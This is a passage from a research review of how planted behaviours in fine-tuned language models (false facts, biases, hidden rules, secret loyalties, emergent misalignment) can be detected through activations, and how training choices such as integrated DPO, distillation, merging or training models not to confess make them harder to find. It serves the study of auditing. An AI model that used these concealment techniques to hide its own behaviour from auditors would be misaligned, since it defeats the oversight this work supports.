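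The causal test covered only false facts, and the explanation fits the cat-loving model less well. Its training data consisted of numbers, yet Patchscope produced "cat" and "kitty". A constant direction can apparently reflect a preference the model acquired as well as a subject in its training data.

### The effect of mixing in unrelated data

If overfitting causes the trace, training on other text at the same time should weaken it. For example, a constant push towards cake-related words might lower the loss by 0.10 on cake documents but raise it by 0.02 on other text. A push that operates only when the text is about baking would lower the loss on cake documents by the same amount without raising it on other text. Training on cake documents alone would favour neither. With two ordinary documents for every cake document, the constant push lowers the average loss by (0.10 − 2 × 0.02) / 3 =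 0.02, while the conditional one lowers it by 0.10 / 3 = 0.033, so training should favour the conditional push.

Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 samples of pretraining text to 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact. Even one pretraining sample for every ten synthetic documents made the trace much weaker. With one sample per document, none of the agents achieved an average grade above 2. With two per document, steering with the difference barely increased the output's similarity to the training documents, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

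Mixing also weakened the planted belief, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of true and false accounts. The loss was greatest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared at the smallest amount of mixing. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the belief weakened much less as the trace faded. A model can therefore hold a planted belief without making its subject prominent in every context, and a method that depends on the constant direction may miss the belief once that direction is gone.

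The weaker trace also affected the model less. In the models trained with two ordinary samples per synthetic document, removing the direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents by about half as much as before. Using fewer synthetic documents also reduced the trace, but again weakened the belief.

For emergent misalignment, the researchers mixed the bad advice with ordinary chat data. This reduced the trace but did not eliminate it, and the agent with activation readings still did better than the one with only 50 prompts. The misalignment persisted, so it does not seem to be just a side effect of training only on bad advice. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the planted behaviour. Later results conflict with this advice, and *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) advises against adding chat data by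 default.

### Does broader training leave a trace?

Minder and colleagues also compared three pretrained models with their developers' chat versions. They found no clear trace of chat training in the activation differences, with one possible exception. At one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" counted as relevant, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these phrases were common in the training data.

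The researchers did not have the developers' training data, so they used a public chat dataset and gave the grader only a general description of chat training. The test also suits narrow training better, because cake-baking has a recognizable vocabulary that "answer all kinds of questions helpfully" lacks. Chat training could add a constant direction to every activation without that direction matching any obvious words. The result therefore shows that broad training is harder to read in this way, but not that its changes are spread over many directions.

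Training on moderately broad data left a faint trace. The researchers examined three models that their developers had adapted to biomedical, food, or satellite and aerial images. Few of the tokens were relevant, but the agent could still sometimes identify the subject from the readings. The training examples varied more than those for the false facts, which fits the idea that a shared theme produces the trace.

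### A salient direction is not a location

Salience makes a planted behaviour easy to detect, but it doesn't show which parts of the model produce it. For example, the activations of two fine-tuned models could both shift by 1.0 along a "cake" direction by the tenth layer. In the first model, layer 3 adds the whole shift, while in the second, each of the first ten layers adds 0.1. The activation difference after layer 10 is the same, so Patchscope and steering give the same results for both. But the mechanism would be much easier to find in the first model by patching one layer at a time.

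Minder and colleagues' main experiments used only the middle layer, because they expected it to have the richest representations. They could also read the trace at all four depths they checked in two models: a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the way through. Relevant tokens were most common in the last layer, and steering worked best from the middle. Since the residual stream carries earlier additions forward, a trace in the last layer may have come from any layer before it. The trace appeared both when they used low-rank adapters and when they trained all the weights, and it was slightly stronger with full training, so it isn't just an artifact of restricting the change to a few directions.

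They also tried to prevent the trace by removing its directions from the middle layer throughout fine-tuning. A substantial trace still formed in all three models, and the agent's performance suggested an improvement in only one. The models may have learned the same theme along other directions, or in layers that the intervention did not protect.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the direction of a fine-tuned change and the layer it occupies are separate questions. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options, and the model could then describe itself as risky. In one version of the experiment, they trained a rank-64 adapter in a single layer. The adapter could have used up to 64 output directions, but the vectors it added lay almost along one line,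 even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

For this behaviour, a single adapter in any layer from about 20 to 30 worked as well as adapters in every layer. The behaviour needed only one direction, but an adapter could add it at any of these layers. In another task, the researchers trained the added vector itself, without an adapter. Different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, unlike the shared direction found in emergent misalignment. So a behaviour that uses a single direction may have several that would work.

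Researchers can identify a fine-tune's subject without looking inside the model. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the logits of the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text and collected the tokens whose scores rose most often. These tokens revealed the training subject better than the activation difference lens did, but logits come from the whole model, so they don't show which layers or components changed.

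The constant direction may not be the largest part of what fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that in models trained to play the secret-word game, prompts about the game shifted activations roughly three to five times as far as neutral prompts did. Much of the change therefore appears only when the planted behaviour is relevant, and an average over unrelated text leaves it out. To find the components that carry out the behaviour, researchers would still have to patch activations on prompts that elicit it.

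## Does more realistic training make planted behaviours harder to find?

If narrow training makes a planted behaviour easy to read from a model's activations, more realistic training should make it harder. Researchers have tested this by planting the same behaviour in several ways. The behaviour was usually harder to read when they built it into the original preference training or trained the model on another model's answers. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Training that damages a model may also hide a planted behaviour from some methods. Most of these experiments test whether someone can read the behaviour from activations, so they provide little evidence about which parts of the model cause it.

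### One behaviour, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 model organisms from OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, which each have about 1 billion weights. They planted three harmless behaviours: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military topics.

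Most of the training methods start from a finished model, as is usual for model organisms. The researchers used three kinds of data, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data:

- **Transcripts:** supervised fine-tuning on answers that show the behaviour.
- **Synthetic documents:** supervised fine-tuning on texts, such as news articles, that convey it indirectly.
- **Preference pairs:** direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers in which only the preferred one shows the behaviour.

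The remaining method, integrated DPO, works the behaviour into the model's original preference training instead of adding a separate fine-tuning stage. The researchers could repeat this training for OLMo because its training data are public. They added or rewrote less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs, to approximate original data that happened to encourage the behaviour. By contrast, the OLMo submarine model trained only on transcripts had 1,040 training examples, all of which showed the behaviour.

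### Why the behaviours had to be equally strong

A model that mentions submarines in 90% of its answers about war is probably easier to detect than one that does so in 20%, however they learned to do it. The researchers therefore measured how often each model showed its behaviour on relevant prompts, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed it about equally often.

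On 435 test prompts, nearly all versions showed the planted behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The integrated OLMo models gave false baking facts in 31% of answers (3% for the original model), favoured Italian food in 12% (originally 3%) and mentioned submarines in 81% (originally 21%). The largest gap was for the OLMo baking models trained on documents, which gave false facts in 23–24% of answers.

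The behaviours rarely appeared on unrelated prompts. The researchers also checked whether a language model could guess the behaviour from ordinary answers to such prompts. It often came close for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left submarine models of that type out of the main comparison. The models could still differ in other ways. For example, two models could mention submarines equally often, but one might do it at much greater length.

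### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

The researchers examined the models with steering and the logit lens, as in the work on activation differences, and with two newer methods. One of these, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave the oracle activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, and it described the differences in words. Another language model, which did not know the behaviour, guessed it from these descriptions. The oracle's accuracy is the share of judgements in which the guess was rated correct.

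The Jacobian lens is a correction to the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer. Later layers may represent the same information along different directions, so the Jacobian lens first estimates what the activation will become. Leaving out normalization, it computes

token scores = U J h

where h is the activation, U is the matrix that converts final activations into logits, and J records how small changes in h affect the final activation, averaged over many texts. Suppose later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The logit lens would read (1, 0) as the token for the first coordinate, while the Jacobian lens would correctly read it as the token for the second.

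### Integrated training and distillation

The integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for nearly every behaviour, on both base models. Oracle accuracy averaged 10.8% for the integrated models and 41.1% for all the directly trained models. For submarines, the logit lens gave relevant tokens a total probability of 69% in the OLMo model trained only on transcripts and 3% in the integrated one, though both mentioned submarines in at least 75% of their test answers. For Italian food, however, the integrated model scored relatively high with the logit lens.

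Some of the difference may come from the choice of baseline. The researchers subtracted the activations of the model that each organism's training started from. For an integrated OLMo model, this baseline is OLMo before preference training, so the activation difference includes everything else the model learned in that stage. This could make the planted behaviour harder to pick out even if its mechanism were just as compact.

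The researchers also made 96 students by distillation. A teacher model with the behaviour answered prompts on the relevant subject, and a clean model then trained on its answers. Teacher and student always had different base models, because models that share a base can pass on traits through hidden signals in the data. Students were much harder to read than directly trained models:

| Models | Average oracle accuracy |
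|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Distillation here is also supervised fine-tuning on transcripts, so such fine-tuning doesn't always make a behaviour easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, and that a distilled student doesn't pick up this style because it learns from a teacher's ordinary answers.

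The behaviour also appeared in a smaller share of the students' training data. The researchers kept the teachers' answers whether or not they showed the behaviour. The Italian-food teachers showed it in only about one in eight answers to test prompts about food, so most of the answers their students trained on were probably ordinary.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues found that even a little unrelated text greatly weakened the trace of a false fact, but in *The Model Organism Lottery*, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Accuracy fell substantially in two of the eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Logit lens results tended towards lower readability, but many were too weak to distinguish from noise.

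Matching the behaviour's strength may explain part of the disagreement, because mixing also weakened the planted belief in the earlier experiments, though much less in some models than in others.

The effect also depends on the type of training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues applied Patchscope, the token-reading method from the activation difference lens, to 19 of the OLMo models. Mixing didn't remove the constant trace from the cake models trained on documents, where 22.5% of the tokens were relevant without mixing and 25.2% with it. For Italian food, mixing reduced the share from 4.6% to 0.3% after training on documents. In the cake models trained on transcripts or preference pairs, almost no tokens were relevant even without mixing, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave a constant trace.

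### Rankings that did not carry over

The ranking of training methods by how readable their models were changed from one behaviour to another, which makes the effect of the method hard to correct for. For the cake facts, the ranking also changed with the base model, but for Italian food it stayed largely the same across base models. New submarine models trained on data that a language model had written from scratch were usually harder to read than those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets, although both kinds mentioned submarines about equally often.

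Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences. When the researchers trained the OLMo cake models with three different data orders, the scores varied much less than they did between training methods. However, they repeated the training only for the cake facts, which were generally hard to read in any version.

The ranking also depends on whether the original model is available for comparison. The 69% and 3% for the submarine models came from differences between each model's activations and the original's. When applied to each model's own activations, the logit lens gave relevant tokens a probability of 0.02% in the transcript-trained model and 0.08% in the integrated one. The transcript-trained model was therefore slightly harder to read without the original, though it was much easier to read with it. An auditor may have no clean earlier version of a real model, so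 a test based on activation differences could be too easy however the researchers planted the behaviour.

Detection also depends on the prompts. Szablewski and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, to 12 of the Gemma models. On unrelated prompts, only one model had more relevant features than expected from noise, but on military prompts all five submarine models did. The method could therefore detect the submarine behaviour, but an auditor would have to know which subject to ask about.

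### Planted rules that circuit tracing did not reveal

The methods discussed so far look for signs of a behaviour in activations or output text. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also tested gradient-based methods and circuit tracing on *Pando* (2026), a collection of 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B with hidden decision rules. For example, a model might receive ten facts about a car and recommend buying it if the year is 2010 or earlier. Other rules were decision trees that used up to four of the facts.

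An agent saw a model's answers to ten questions, along with the output of one interpretability method on the same questions. It then had to predict the model's answers to 90 more. The researchers also wanted to know whether a method added anything to what the agent could learn by asking the model. They therefore trained some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. They prove that the most a method can add to the best achievable accuracy is

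0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information that the method provides about the new answer beyond the earlier answers, any explanation and the new question itself. If I is 0.02 (measured in nats, which use natural logarithms), the method can raise accuracy by at most 0.1. If the model's own explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and the method adds nothing.

The table shows results for models trained without explanations. An agent's score for naming facts goes up when it names a fact that the rule uses and down when it names any other fact.

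| Extra information | Accuracy on new questions | Score for naming the right facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Relevance patching, which works backwards from the output to score how much each fact contributed, helped most. Circuit tracing, which builds a graph of the features that lead to an answer, did not help. When models gave true explanations, the best method was to have them continue after "yes, because" or "no, because", which was 81.8% accurate.

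Zhong and colleagues also found that, in the car models, whether the rule used a fact accounted for an extra 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only an extra 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. A model can represent a car's brand prominently even when its rule doesn't use the brand.

These planted rules are local in some respects. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters on only the query and value matrices of the attention heads, so the change to each matrix used at most eight directions and the MLP weights stayed the same. Circuit tracing still did not help the agent, so restricting the weight change doesn't guarantee that a method will reveal the behaviour. However, the test covers which facts in the prompt matter, not which components use them, so it doesn't show whether circuit tracing found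 the right heads.

The rules also left almost no constant trace. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car models and found that only 1.4% of Patchscope tokens were relevant, even though the training data were very narrow. This fits the idea that the trace appears because training makes the vocabulary of the training text more likely everywhere. These models learned only to answer "yes" or "no", so training did not reward them for producing words about cars.

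### Can damage from training hide a behaviour?

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should show the behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and produce natural reasoning and activations. They measured knowledge with MMLU and conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers. To test whether reasoning was natural, they asked a language model to distinguish the organism's solutions to mathematics problems from the original model's.

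The 80 car models kept 86% of the original model's MT-Bench score. Their reasoning scored only 47% for naturalness, where 100% means the judge could do no better than chance. When the researchers retrained the same rules with DPO, the MT-Bench figure rose to about 94% and naturalness to about 88%.

They then repeated the agent experiment on both versions and checked whether changes in the validation scores were related to changes in each method's accuracy. The relation was clearest for the logit lens, where the scores explained 25% of the variation in the change in accuracy, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. The logit lens tended to improve most on models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most.

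In one model, the rule depended partly on whether the car was a BMW or a Toyota. On questions where the model rejected a BMW, the brand appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. The agent's average accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56% to 76%.

Comparing different models at a single point gave a misleading result, so it was important to measure changes. Among the original car models, every agent that used a language model did better on those with higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores, including the agent with no interpretability method. That agent saw only ten correct applications of the rule, so the model's general ability could not have affected its results. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the rules. Some trees were effectively much simpler than their depth suggested, which made them easier to guess and apparently less damaging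 to learn. After the researchers adjusted for this, the pattern disappeared.

They also found that the 19 OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery* were more readable with the logit lens when they stayed closer to the original model. Within each behaviour, the rank correlation was 0.76 with MMLU and 0.61 with MT-Bench, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures are for the logit lens on the models' own activations. On activation differences, the correlation with MMLU was 0.16, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative.

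The 0.76 correlation is weak evidence that damage hides a behaviour. DPO models did better than supervised ones on both MMLU and the logit lens, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this difference explains most of the correlation. The two transcript-trained submarine models are also evidence against damage as the cause, because they had the same logit lens score even though one kept 98% of the original's MMLU score and the other 92%. The retrained car models are better evidence because all of them switched from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, but they still show only a correlation.

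The relation did not hold consistently in larger models. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as preferring low-intensity medication for Asian patients, and used the Jacobian lens to read the 163 versions that showed a bias strongly enough to test. For the racial bias, the lens returned more bias-related tokens in models that retained better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). It returned fewer for the gender and age biases when models retained better conversational ability (−0.40 and −0.49).

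### Advice on building model organisms

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning because it damaged the original model's abilities less. In the medical models, they had to add a term that directly rewards the preferred answer, since ordinary DPO only raises that answer's probability relative to the rejected one. With a typical weight on this term, the age bias appeared in 63% of relevant answers on average, compared with 17% without the term.

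Their advice against adding chat data is based on the medical models. In all six comparisons, the added data made the reasoning less natural, partly because the models copied the data's style. One dataset raised the share of reasoning in bullet points to 11%, from 1.5% in the original model. The medical models trained without chat data had almost no constant trace in their activations, so there was little for the chat data to remove. A researcher planting a behaviour with synthetic documents might still have reason to try adding chat data.

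Their last recommendation is to merge the finished organism with the original model by averaging the weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

With q = 0.8, for example, a weight that training changed by 0.010 keeps a change of 0.008. In one model with the age bias, the behaviour was as strong at q = 0.8 as before merging, but fell below the researchers' threshold at 0.6 and lower. As q decreased, accuracy on medical questions recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's accuracy.

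Merging the trained model with the original shrinks every weight change by the same factor, so the changes keep their locations, directions and relative sizes. The merged model may resemble the original more closely in conversation, but the planted mechanism is just as localized in its weights.

Szablewski and colleagues instead recommend testing each method on organisms made in many ways, with behaviours of matched strength, so that conclusions don't depend on one way of planting a behaviour. For a difficult test that takes little compute, they suggest distilling from a DPO-trained teacher. This produced students at least as hard to read as the integrated models, without repeating the original preference training.

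### Larger models trained to hide their behaviour

The training method also matters in much larger models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties. They planted each behaviour with either transcripts or synthetic documents, then trained the models not to confess to it. The second step used either supervised fine-tuning or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also trains the model away from examples of confessions. Combining the behaviours and methods gave 56 models.

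An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Behaviours planted with documents were easier to find than those planted with transcripts. Among models with supervised training against confessing, methods that use activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour was planted with documents, but made little difference when it was planted with transcripts. The gains did not carry over to models trained with KTO, where methods that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse.

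Prompting alone was even more effective on the same models, so the result above doesn't necessarily mean that documents leave an unusually readable mechanism. When another language model wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, the agent identified 83–87% of the behaviours planted with documents. The documents described evaluations in which the model had shown its behaviour, so training may have taught the model to describe the behaviour as well as perform it. The transcript data also included an equal number of ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviours across training methods, so differences in strength could explain part of the result.

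### Planting behaviours during pretraining

Integrated DPO changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier to be harder to detect, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learns, but they did not test this.

The Hubble suite could help with such a test. It pairs ordinary language models with versions pretrained on data that also contained inserted passages, such as biographies and book extracts, each repeated a controlled number of times. These passages test memorization, not behaviours like a fixation on submarines, and neither *The Model Organism Lottery* nor *AuditBench* used the suite. Researchers know what its developers inserted, but not which weights or components store it. They could still use a deletion test like that of Chang and colleagues to check whether passages planted in pretraining take more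 neurons to erase than the same passages planted by fine-tuning.

Activation patching could test more directly whether integrated training spreads a mechanism across more components. A researcher could patch activations from the original model into the integrated and transcript-trained submarine models on military prompts, and count how many components must be patched to remove most mentions of submarines. If the integrated model needed many more, its lower readability would probably reflect a more distributed mechanism. If both needed about the same number, the integrated model's behaviour would be harder to read even though it wasn't produced by more components.
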